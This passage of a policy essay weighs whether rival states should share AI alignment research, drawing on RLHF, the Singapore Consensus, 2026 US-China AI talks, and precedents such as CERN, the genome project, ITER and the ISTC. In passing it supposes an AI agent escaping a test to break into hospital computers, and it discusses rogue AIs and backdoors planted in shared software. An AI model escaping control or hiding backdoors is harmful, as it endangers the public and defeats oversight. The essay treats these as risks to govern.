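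The history of one alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggests that this fear is reasonable. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing a list. Developers can then train it on people's preferences:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.
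4. They train the original model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

Alignment researchers wanted a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare pairs of short video clips, so nobody had to define a good backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year.

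*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives human feedback as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. A rival that already had an equivalent method would gain nothing from learning it, but one without it would gain a lot, particularly if it was short of chips, because it could get more useful answers from a model it could already run. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so American officials have reason to worry about this kind of help.

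Research partnerships can also build up a rival's industry more gradually. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual nets, a design that greatly advanced deep learning around the world. But the laboratory also developed Chinese expertise, and its first head went on to found 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

### Help for an authoritarian state

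An aligned system will serve bad goals as well as good ones. A censorship ministry could follow the same four training steps but tell the people who compare a chatbot's answers to reject any criticism of the government.

The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* warns that AI could remove three limits on dictators, who now need workers to keep the economy running, enforcers who may refuse an order, and more informers than they can trust. AI systems could replace all of these people. The post argues that publishing alignment methods would protect against authoritarian rule by helping the public oversee secret state projects. But better alignment would also make AI enforcers more dependable for a dictator.

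Sharing alignment research with an authoritarian state does more harm if it gives the state abilities it couldn't develop alone. Developers can already train chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects, so keeping new research secret wouldn't prevent ordinary censorship. A reliable way to control highly capable autonomous systems would help such a state much more. But without it, the state might deploy these systems anyway and lose control of them, which could endanger people everywhere. Democratic governments could also misuse these methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

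### What each kind of research gives away

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of doing safety research with a rival:

- It could make the most capable AI systems more powerful everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the research.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in computer networks that a country depends on.
- It could give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

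They apply these to four areas of research, and judge protocols and verification easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little and don't make anyone's models more capable. The main danger is political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

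Verification research, such as work on confirming how much compute a developer used, rarely teaches anyone how to build a better model, because verification mostly checks what the developer has already disclosed. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that would let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

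Infrastructure is harder to share because computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous systems. Joint infrastructure may also require a country to describe its existing systems to a rival.

Evaluations can indirectly help improve a model, because testers often need to find out how to get the best performance from it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival might also learn about cyberattacks from a test of whether a model can help with one, and use the test score as a target.

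There are big differences within each area, so a funder would need to judge individual projects.

| Research area | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed procedures for national security |
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a developer used | Inspections that reveal a data centre's security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A large shared computing cluster |
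| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests for cyberattack or weapons skills |

Bucknall and colleagues don't rank methods for training aligned models, which an alignment fund would mainly pay for. Training on human feedback would probably rank among the hardest to share safely if it were new and secret. A study of why models cheat would usually reveal less, although a developer could use it to build more reliable products. Protocols and verification are the easiest areas to share, but they would help countries reach and check agreements more than they would add to knowledge about alignment.

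### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on a fairly long list of research they would like to see. Singapore's government organised a conference in April 2025 that led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a second in May 2026 that led to Casper and Mindermann's updated version. Contributors to the update include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Two contributors work for a think tank under China's industry ministry.

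Both versions describe "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can share research without losing much. Their analogy is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. An air crash can make people afraid to fly with anyone, and a serious AI accident could likewise damage trust in every developer.

The comparison with aviation safety is limited because some alignment methods also make AI systems more capable. Explaining why a door failed does little to change Boeing's military or commercial power relative to Airbus. A company would be much less willing to give away a new engine that is both safer and more powerful.

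Casper and Mindermann list verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations among the areas where rival states have a mutual interest. They cite Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because some evaluations are less sensitive than others. Two countries could easily share a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users. They could also agree on how much help with biological weapons is too much without showing each other the questions they use to measure it.

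The Consensus is an agreement about research priorities but doesn't commit any government to pay for the work or share the results. It also leaves out "areas of sensitive intellectual property", which could cover a lot of valuable alignment research if companies interpret the phrase broadly.

### Publishing alignment and hiding capabilities

The usual proposal is to publish alignment methods and keep capability research secret. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* claims that a state would lose no strategic advantage by doing this, because alignment only helps a state avoid losing control of its AI.

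The post then acknowledges that human feedback improves both alignment and capability. It suggests removing the details that help with capability, even if this makes the results harder to reproduce, and accepting a small loss when they can't be removed. An independent authority would decide what counts as alignment. This is sensible, but publication would sometimes have a downside that somebody has to estimate.

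The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) also distinguishes between kinds of openness. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is probably beneficial. He is more worried about sharing source code and scientific advances, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI becomes very powerful, leaving the leader less time for precautions.

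A made-up example shows how this applies to a method that does both. The leading country is six months ahead and plans to spend four of those months on precautions. With those precautions, its system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's has a 20% chance. If both countries release their systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 21.6%.

Suppose the leader publishes a method that cuts its rival's risk from 20% to 10% but also helps the rival catch up by three months. The leader then has time for only three months of precautions, so its own risk rises to 5%. The chance of at least one disaster falls to 14.5%, so publishing is still worthwhile. But if the method cut the rival's risk only to 18%, the chance of at least one disaster would rise slightly, to 22.1%.

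The leader might refuse to publish even in the better case, because it would lose half its lead. A government will share too little if it cares only about staying ahead, and may share too much if it ignores its lead. If the leader publishes a method that doesn't improve the rival's capabilities, it keeps its full six-month lead and still makes the rival safer.

Publishing some capability research could tighten a race, as Bostrom worries, even though Gan's model suggests that publishing all of it immediately would slow one. States are unlikely to publish everything, so Bostrom's worry is more relevant to policy.

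### Can research come before trust?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, but that such cooperation might succeed where other measures fail. If both claims are true, the best time to start cooperating is before the race intensifies.

The paper argues that the two countries are probably not yet in an all-out race, partly because their AI work lacks the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. It also cites repeated US decisions to loosen chip export restrictions, but this evidence is now weaker because the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again in November.

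Rival states can share safety technology without trusting each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries were enemies, but neither wanted the other to fire a missile by accident. Bucknall and colleagues write that early links were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But an alignment method for a frontier model may be much harder to separate from the model itself.

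Cooperation among scientists has also survived poor relations between governments. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still ahead in the latest complete figures. This cooperation is still a small part of the field, because most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

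The amount of trust a country needs depends on how it shares the work:

- To publish a method, it doesn't need to trust its rival, as long as it is confident that the method won't help the rival too much.
- To use a rival's published method, it needs enough detail to check for mistakes or hidden flaws.
- To develop verification tools together, it needs to let the rival's experts examine the tools but not its best models.
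- To share a laboratory or computing cluster, it needs confidence that its partner won't steal secrets or tamper with the equipment.

Governments could therefore start by publishing, then work on verification, and consider a joint laboratory only if that goes well. The United States and Soviet Union similarly worked together on ways to check nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control agreements.

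*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that sharing alignment research would also signal that a country wants to avoid a race. But the signal may be weak, because a country that intends to race could still publish research if it lost nothing by doing so. Giving up something valuable would be more convincing, but that is what governments are most reluctant to do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

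American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a joint research programme.

Contacts between the US and China increased in September 2026, before a summit at the White House. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the preparatory meetings as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva talks came earlier. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the American side wanted a way for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

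Going into the meeting, Xi Jinping publicly called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, though the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

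In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into an American hospital's computers, China might call it a company matter, while the United States might suspect an attack. A shared definition of an incident would help, and Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the easier things for rivals to work on.

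On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official dialogue has come to alignment research. Officials could describe how they organise tests without revealing their most sensitive results. The exchange would help them find misaligned models but not build aligned ones. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

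Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

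The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

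None of these agreements appears to include a joint research project, a shared laboratory or a budget for alignment. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they work together. The United States and China are still at the coordination stage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could add a small research project to the dialogue then, though neither has said he will.

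### Unofficial talks

In meetings that diplomats call track 2 dialogues, scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments aren't ready to endorse. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Venice statement called for global research funds, are one example.

Talks between experts cost very little. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes a $100,000 grant for a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts, run by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A further €115,000 paid for talks in Thailand about AI and biological weapons. Even a programme the size of Britain's Alignment Project could afford several such meetings a year.

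Founders Pledge hopes that dialogues between scientists from rival states will correct exaggerated fears. In the 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a large stockpile of intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had only four when this effort began, compared with about 40 for the United States. Scientists who meet regularly might notice a similar mistake about AI, if they know enough about their own country's secret work.

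Participants in dialogues between rival states often won't know enough, and some may lie or spy. Founders Pledge recommends meeting in other countries, asking for evidence, and checking participants' claims against other sources. A dialogue could also alarm officials by revealing how advanced a rival is.

Track 2 dialogues can still help states prepare for formal agreements. Founders Pledge credits the Pugwash Conferences, meetings between scientists during the Cold War, with leading to treaties that limited nuclear tests and missile defences. That probably overstates the scientists' role, since governments had their own reasons to sign. But officials who decide to cooperate can move faster if experts have already worked out the technical details.

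### Starting without the two leaders

Countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore can fund alignment research without waiting for an agreement between the United States and China. They can publish it in English and Chinese and invite American and Chinese researchers to test it. Developers in the United States and China could then use the methods without their governments having to admit that they needed help.

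Such a programme would have less access to frontier models, and it couldn't guarantee to either government that the other would hold back. But it could develop verification tools that both governments might trust more than tools built by a rival. Singapore has shown that a smaller country can bring scientists from both sides together.

The organisers would need a policy on dual-use results before they awarded any grants. A global fund could ask every team about the four dangers that Bucknall and colleagues identify, publish low-risk work immediately, and have outside experts review the rest. If the reviewers expected a method to help a rival catch up substantially but improve safety only slightly, the fund could delay publication or release only the parts that others need to make their systems safer.

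## What did earlier public science programmes do to rivalry?

Earlier public science programmes produced a lot of useful knowledge but did little to end rivalry. States mostly shared research when none of them had much to lose by it. When a public programme to sequence the human genome faced a private competitor, both sped up. The most encouraging case is a fund that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, but it opened after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

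None of these cases is very close to AI, as the table shows.

| | Commercial value | Speed of change | Main actors | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (particle physics) | Low | Slow, since accelerators take years to build | Twelve founding states | Published results |
| Human Genome Project | High, through drugs and patents | About 13 years to a fixed goal | One public consortium and one company | Anyone can sequence the same DNA again |
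| ITER (nuclear fusion) | Low until fusion power works | Decades | Seven members | Parts that members deliver |
| International Science and Technology Center (weapons scientists) | Low for the civilian research | Slow | Four founding members and thousands of scientists | Work on a project, but not what a scientist tells others |
| Frontier AI | Very high | New models every few months | A few developers, mostly in two rival states | A model's behaviour in tests, which may be misleading |

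### CERN and its Soviet counterpart

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The usual account is that they wanted to unite scientists from countries that had recently been at war and to share the rising cost of nuclear physics. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) quotes this account and partly disputes it. Sharing the cost would have been reason enough, since most of the states could not afford a large accelerator alone.

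CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. These rules make cooperation easier, because a member that distrusts its partners has few secrets to protect. An alignment laboratory would find the rules harder to follow, because a method that makes an AI agent obey instructions would also interest an army.

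CERN's members had fought each other in the Second World War, but their main rival in the 1950s was the Soviet Union, which didn't join. In March 1956 it and ten other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, according to JINR's *History*. Each laboratory shared costs among friendly states. If an AI laboratory modelled on CERN left out China or the United States, the excluded country could likewise found a rival laboratory with its own partners.

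The two sides did cooperate later. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) describes a 1967 agreement under which CERN provided equipment and expertise for a Soviet accelerator that would soon be the most powerful of its type in the world. CERN was helping a rival overtake it, which few AI developers would do. But physicists on both sides could gain from experiments on the new machine, and neither government expected the results to give it a decisive military advantage.

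Computers were more controversial. British computers linked to the collaboration caused serious friction between Britain and the United States, and the CIA became involved. Governments presumably worried less about particle physics than about what else the Soviet Union might do with the computers. AI researchers who shared chips would face the same problem.

It is hard to tell whether shared physics research improved relations between rivals or simply benefited when relations improved. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto) describes exchanges that grew from the 1950s to the détente of the 1970s and were closely tied to Cold War politics throughout. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN cut some of its ties with the Dubna laboratory in Russia. In March 2022, it barred its own scientists from the laboratory's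 scientific councils and committees, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024).

CERN is therefore good evidence that countries can jointly fund research and publish it for decades, but weak evidence that joint research calms a race, because its members weren't racing each other for anything as valuable as advanced AI. CERN's most commercially important invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product, and the laboratory gave it away in 1993. Governments might have been less generous if they had known what it would be worth.

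### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project competed for a valuable prize against a determined rival. It began in 1990 and aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) gives a projected cost of $3 billion over 15 years, or $200 million a year, and lists 20 universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China.

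In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new DNA sequences every day. The rule reflected a belief in free access, but it also had practical uses. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces it to biologists studying a small worm, who shared data daily to catch errors and coordinate their work. Two laboratories that can see each other's results are less likely to sequence the same stretch of DNA. Alignment researchers could benefit in the same way, for example by publishing failed experiments so that others don't repeat them.

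In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a privately funded competitor to the Human Genome Project. The company, later named Celera, had $300 million in funding, according to miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project*. Venter planned to finish sequencing the genome by 2001 and sell access to the data. He also intended to file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes and full patents on a few hundred, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

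The public side responded within days, when the Wellcome Trust, a British charity helping to fund the project, announced more money for sequencing. A few months later, the project's leaders moved their deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. They had earlier dismissed Celera's plan as likely to produce only a rough draft with many holes. The two teams announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, about 18 months before the public project's target for its draft. The public project finished in April 2003.

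Competition was probably one reason for this speed, but not the only one. According to Business of Government, the project's leader, Francis Collins, thought it was behind schedule and was trying to speed it up before Celera existed. Sequencing machines were also getting faster.

Free data made winning less valuable, yet the race sped up. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a company earns $10 million for every month in which nobody else has its data. It expects to finish in 36 months and a public project to finish in 60, which would give it 24 months of sales, worth $240 million. If the public project speeds up and will finish in 40 months, the company's expected sales fall to $40 million. But finishing a month sooner is still worth $10 million, so the company has as much reason to hurry as before. It slows down only if the remaining sales would not cover its costs, in which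 case it gives up.

The public ended up with free access to the data. Celera sold subscriptions for a while, but it turned to drug development in 2002 and put its human data in a public database in 2005. The delay still held back research and product development. The economist Heidi Williams found 20–30% less of both for genes that only Celera had sequenced at first than for genes that were free from the start. The public project's daily publishing shortened the period in which one company controlled the information. It also helped Celera, which could combine the free sequences with its own.

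The strongest parallel with alignment is that a public programme can prevent one company from owning essential knowledge. If a developer found a reliable alignment method and charged rivals for it, a publicly funded team could find an alternative and make it free for everybody. Competition between the two would be welcome, because finding an alignment method sooner does no harm by itself.

A public programme that competed to build the most capable AI would be much more dangerous than one that raced to sequence DNA. Scientists could later correct the errors they made by reading DNA too quickly, whereas they might not get a second attempt after releasing a highly capable AI system too early. Researchers could also check a finished genome by sequencing part of it again, but nobody has an equally dependable check for alignment.

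### Seven members and one reactor

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France that will fuse light atoms to release energy. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the ITER agreement in 2006, when much of the work was still far from commercial use.

ITER has cost much more and taken much longer than its members expected. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) puts the original 2001 construction estimate at about €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion. By October 2025 auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026). The two European figures use different prices and cover different activities, so ITER hasn't really become nine or ten times as expensive. American estimates are probably easier to compare. In 2005 US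 officials expected to pay $1.1 billion and finish in 2013. By 2014 they expected to pay $3.9 billion and finish in 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*.

Dividing the work among members caused part of the trouble. Europe is responsible for 5/11 of construction and the other six members for 1/11 each. Members contribute mostly finished components instead of cash, and they must deliver these whatever they end up costing. Each member's national agency orders its parts, while a central organisation designs and assembles the reactor.

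This arrangement gave the central organisation too little reason to control costs. If a design change saved it €10 million but forced the European agency to spend another €50 million on a building, the central organisation would gain even though the project as a whole lost €40 million. According to the Commission, this problem arose in practice, and repeated design changes helped push Europe's costs more than €2 billion over budget by the end of 2015. The members then created a reserve fund, managed by the head of the central organisation, to pay the agencies for changes that the central organisation makes.

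National politics also affected who ran the project. Japan got to name the first director as consolation for losing the competition to host the reactor, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The second director, also Japanese, said he sometimes couldn't appoint the best-qualified people because of their nationality, though the chairman of ITER's council disagreed. ITER had seven deputy directors, one for each member, until a 2015 reform cut the number to two.

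The project also had to build many first-of-their-kind components, meet stricter safety requirements after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and repair some parts. Nobody has built the same reactor under a single government, so it is impossible to say how much money that would have saved.

ITER's managers presented a plan in 2024 that moves the start of research from 2025 to 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The reactor will be more complete when it starts, so later milestones slip by less than nine years. ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* gives 2036 as the date for full magnetic energy, three years later than previously planned, and 2039 for fusion with the intended fuel, four years later. Assembly has recently gone better, and in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of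 nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

Contributing components has a political advantage because each member's money goes largely to its own companies. European contractors won about €3.6 billion of work between 2008 and 2015. The arrangement also makes members hard to replace. Russia was still taking part in ITER in September 2026 despite European sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma. The arrangement that made ITER clumsy may therefore have helped keep its members together when CERN was cutting its links with Russian institutions.

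But cooperation on ITER hasn't stopped countries from competing over fusion. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published plans to turn decades of publicly funded research into an industrial advantage, Feore reports. The closer fusion gets to the market, the more a country can gain by having its own companies get there first, and AI reached the market long ago.

A joint alignment programme could avoid some of ITER's problems by collecting cash and letting one manager spend it. It also wouldn't need a seven-nation supply chain for software, because teams can send each other code in seconds. Governments would still be tempted to insist on local offices, local chips and senior jobs for their own citizens, and the programme may have to accept a little of this to get their support. It would have to move faster than ITER, because on ITER's schedule many generations of AI models would come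 and go before it produced its main result.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The closest precedent for paying people to leave a dangerous competition began when the Soviet Union collapsed. State funding for Russian science dropped by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that badly paid weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states.

The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in response. They signed the agreement in 1992, and the centre opened in Moscow in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Teams of scientists competed for grants to do civilian research, and each team had to include some people with weapons experience. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by the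 end of 2007 the ISTC had spent $785 million on 2,578 projects with about 69,000 participants. That is roughly $11,300 per participant.

Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, and Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst, tested whether such grants worked. Their survey ran as follows:

1. They chose 20 Russian institutes and university departments in physics, chemistry and biology, all of which had received some ISTC money.
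2. They selected scientists at random from those who had received ISTC grants, those who had applied without success, and those who had never applied.
3. Between November 2002 and January 2003, trained interviewers questioned 602 of them, each of whom received $10. Only 7.4% refused.
4. The scientists answered questions about their work and finances, and about whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work.

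About 21% of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working for a rogue state. Among those who had received Western grants the share was 12%, compared with 25% among those who had not, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. If the grants caused the whole difference, paying 1,000 scientists $11,300 each would reduce the number who would consider it by about 130, at a cost of around $87,000 per scientist dissuaded. That would be cheap compared with the damage one weapons expert could do.

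The grants may not have caused the whole difference, because better scientists were more likely to win them and may also have had better prospects at home. However, Ball and Gerber's 2005 paper found that Russian grants didn't make scientists less willing to go. If talent explained the result, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. But Russian grants tended to be small, so this comparison doesn't settle whether talent explains it.

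The interviewers also told people that the survey would evaluate Western programmes, so scientists who hoped for more grants had a reason to give reassuring answers. Scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea would not necessarily have taken one.

The survey missed some of the scientists who mattered most. Russia's atomic energy ministry wouldn't let the researchers into its institutes, and all 602 scientists surveyed worked in places that had never been officially closed for weapons research. Gerber and Ball later surveyed 600 scientists at closed biological institutes, but those institutes insisted on using their own employees as interviewers, and a scientist might hesitate to tell a colleague about an interest in working for Iran.

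Even a successful programme leaves some risk. If 12% of grant recipients would still consider going, that is 120 of every 1,000. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious harm. They could do it without emigrating, by passing on information while travelling or over the internet.

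A similar American programme, the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, had trouble reaching the right people. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, examined 97 of the programme's projects. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on these projects didn't claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was the opposite of what the programme intended. Some institutes also supplied technology and expertise for a nuclear power plant that Russia was building in Iran. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that lawmakers asked whether American money was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

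An alignment fund could make both mistakes, by paying people who would never have worked on AI capabilities and by freeing a developer to spend its own money on capabilities.

The ISTC's biggest advantage was that the scientists' previous employer could no longer pay them. A government trying to hire people away from frontier AI developers would be competing with some of the best-funded employers in the world. The ISTC's advantage can also disappear quickly. As Russia's economy recovered, a senior Russian nuclear official told American auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. In 2010 Russia decided to leave the ISTC, and the centre's Moscow office stopped work in 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation*. A similar centre for AI might be most useful after a crash in AI investment, when good researchers would be looking for work, but governments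 would need to have the money ready before the crash.

### Does public money replace private money?

Public grants can crowd out private research spending, but they can also attract more of it, which economists call crowding in.

Either effect is hard to measure because governments don't choose industries at random. If they support industries that are already growing, private research will rise alongside public research even if the grants have no effect. If they support industries in decline, grants that help may appear to have done nothing.

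Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, get around this by looking at defence research. A government that fears an enemy may spend much more on military research for reasons largely unrelated to how any particular industry is doing. Aerospace usually receives more of the new money than food production. The economists predicted how much each industry's funding would change when national defence research spending changed, then used only those predicted changes to estimate the effect on private spending. They applied this method to industries in rich countries and to individual French firms.

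Research on earlier programmes found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, private research rose by an extra 5–6% on average, an effect called crowding in. In an industry with £100 million of public research and £400 million of private research, another £10 million from the government would attract £20–24 million from companies. The extra private research also raised productivity, so companies weren't merely paying their scientists more for the same work.

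Public funding might make alignment research more worthwhile for companies, which is the best reason to hope that it would draw in more money. A government could pay for an expensive first study that no company wants to fund alone, train researchers whom companies later hire, or build tests that make a company's own experiments more useful.

But the percentages don't transfer easily to alignment. If governments spent £70 million a year and companies spent £700 million, the same rate would mean that an extra £7 million of public money attracted £35–42 million of private money. It seems unlikely that such a small change in public funding would have so large an effect on companies that already have plenty of money. Experienced alignment researchers are also scarce, so a public programme might hire people whom companies would otherwise have employed. This makes crowding out more likely than in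 an industry that can easily find more engineers.

Crowding in is also less welcome when the research is dual-use. Suppose a government spends £10 million on making AI agents follow long instructions more reliably, and companies respond by investing another £6 million. If the companies spend their money on finding out why agents disobey, the public gets £16 million of alignment research for £10 million. If they spend it on turning the method into more powerful agents, the grant has added £10 million to alignment and £6 million to the race. This is separate from risk compensation, because companies invest more when the method lets them build a better product, even if nobody thinks the systems have become safer.

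Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government funded more research in an industry, private research in that industry also rose in other countries. Defence research was part of a competition between states, and in their data it increased private research spending at home and abroad. A British alignment grant might therefore encourage useful work in America or China, but if the research were dual-use, it might lead companies in a rival country to work harder on capabilities.

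Moretti and colleagues measured total private research, so their results can't show how companies would divide new money between alignment and capabilities. Governments could collect that information from companies that accept public support. They could also pay only for increases in alignment spending. If a company spent £20 million on alignment last year and £30 million this year, the government would match the extra £10 million. Without last year's figure, the government might also pay for the £20 million of work the company was already doing.

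## Should governments run the research themselves?

Governments should probably pay for most alignment research without directing it. Government-run laboratories make sense for work that needs secrecy or legal powers, such as long experiments on unreleased models. A public laboratory that tried to build the most advanced AI systems could make the race worse, unless its members stopped competing outside it.

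### From a safety institute to a monopoly

Proposals for joint laboratories differ most in what they would let the laboratory build. The AI Safety Project, described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), would build the least. Its researchers would study how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse, using models that companies agreed to share and plenty of compute. Ho and colleagues expect governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries to join later.

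Companies might refuse to share their models, since a researcher who can study a model closely may also be able to copy it. Ho and colleagues suggest giving each team only the access its work requires. A team that writes tests can send questions to a model over the internet. A team that studies a model's inner workings needs the model itself, but may be able to use an older one that is less valuable to a thief.

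Two years before he launched LawZero, Yoshua Bengio made a more ambitious proposal. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) calls for a network of independent non-profit laboratories in democratic countries, funded mostly by governments. They would build defensive AI to protect people from "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. Bengio wants the defensive systems to be more intelligent than the rogue ones, so the laboratories would have to work at or beyond the frontier of AI.

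Bengio prefers several laboratories to one because a rogue system from any of them would face other systems of similar strength. But more laboratories also create more chances of a mistake. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of creating a rogue AI. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If a rogue AI from a single laboratory could not be contained, five laboratories would be safer than one only if they could contain a rogue AI at least about four times in five.

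*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a European laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, along with applications and chips. The laboratory would publish its models at first. If a model became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license it to vetted companies. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them.

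Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, then slowly build more capable ones. If it couldn't prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

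| Design | Members | Money and compute | What it could build | Private developers |
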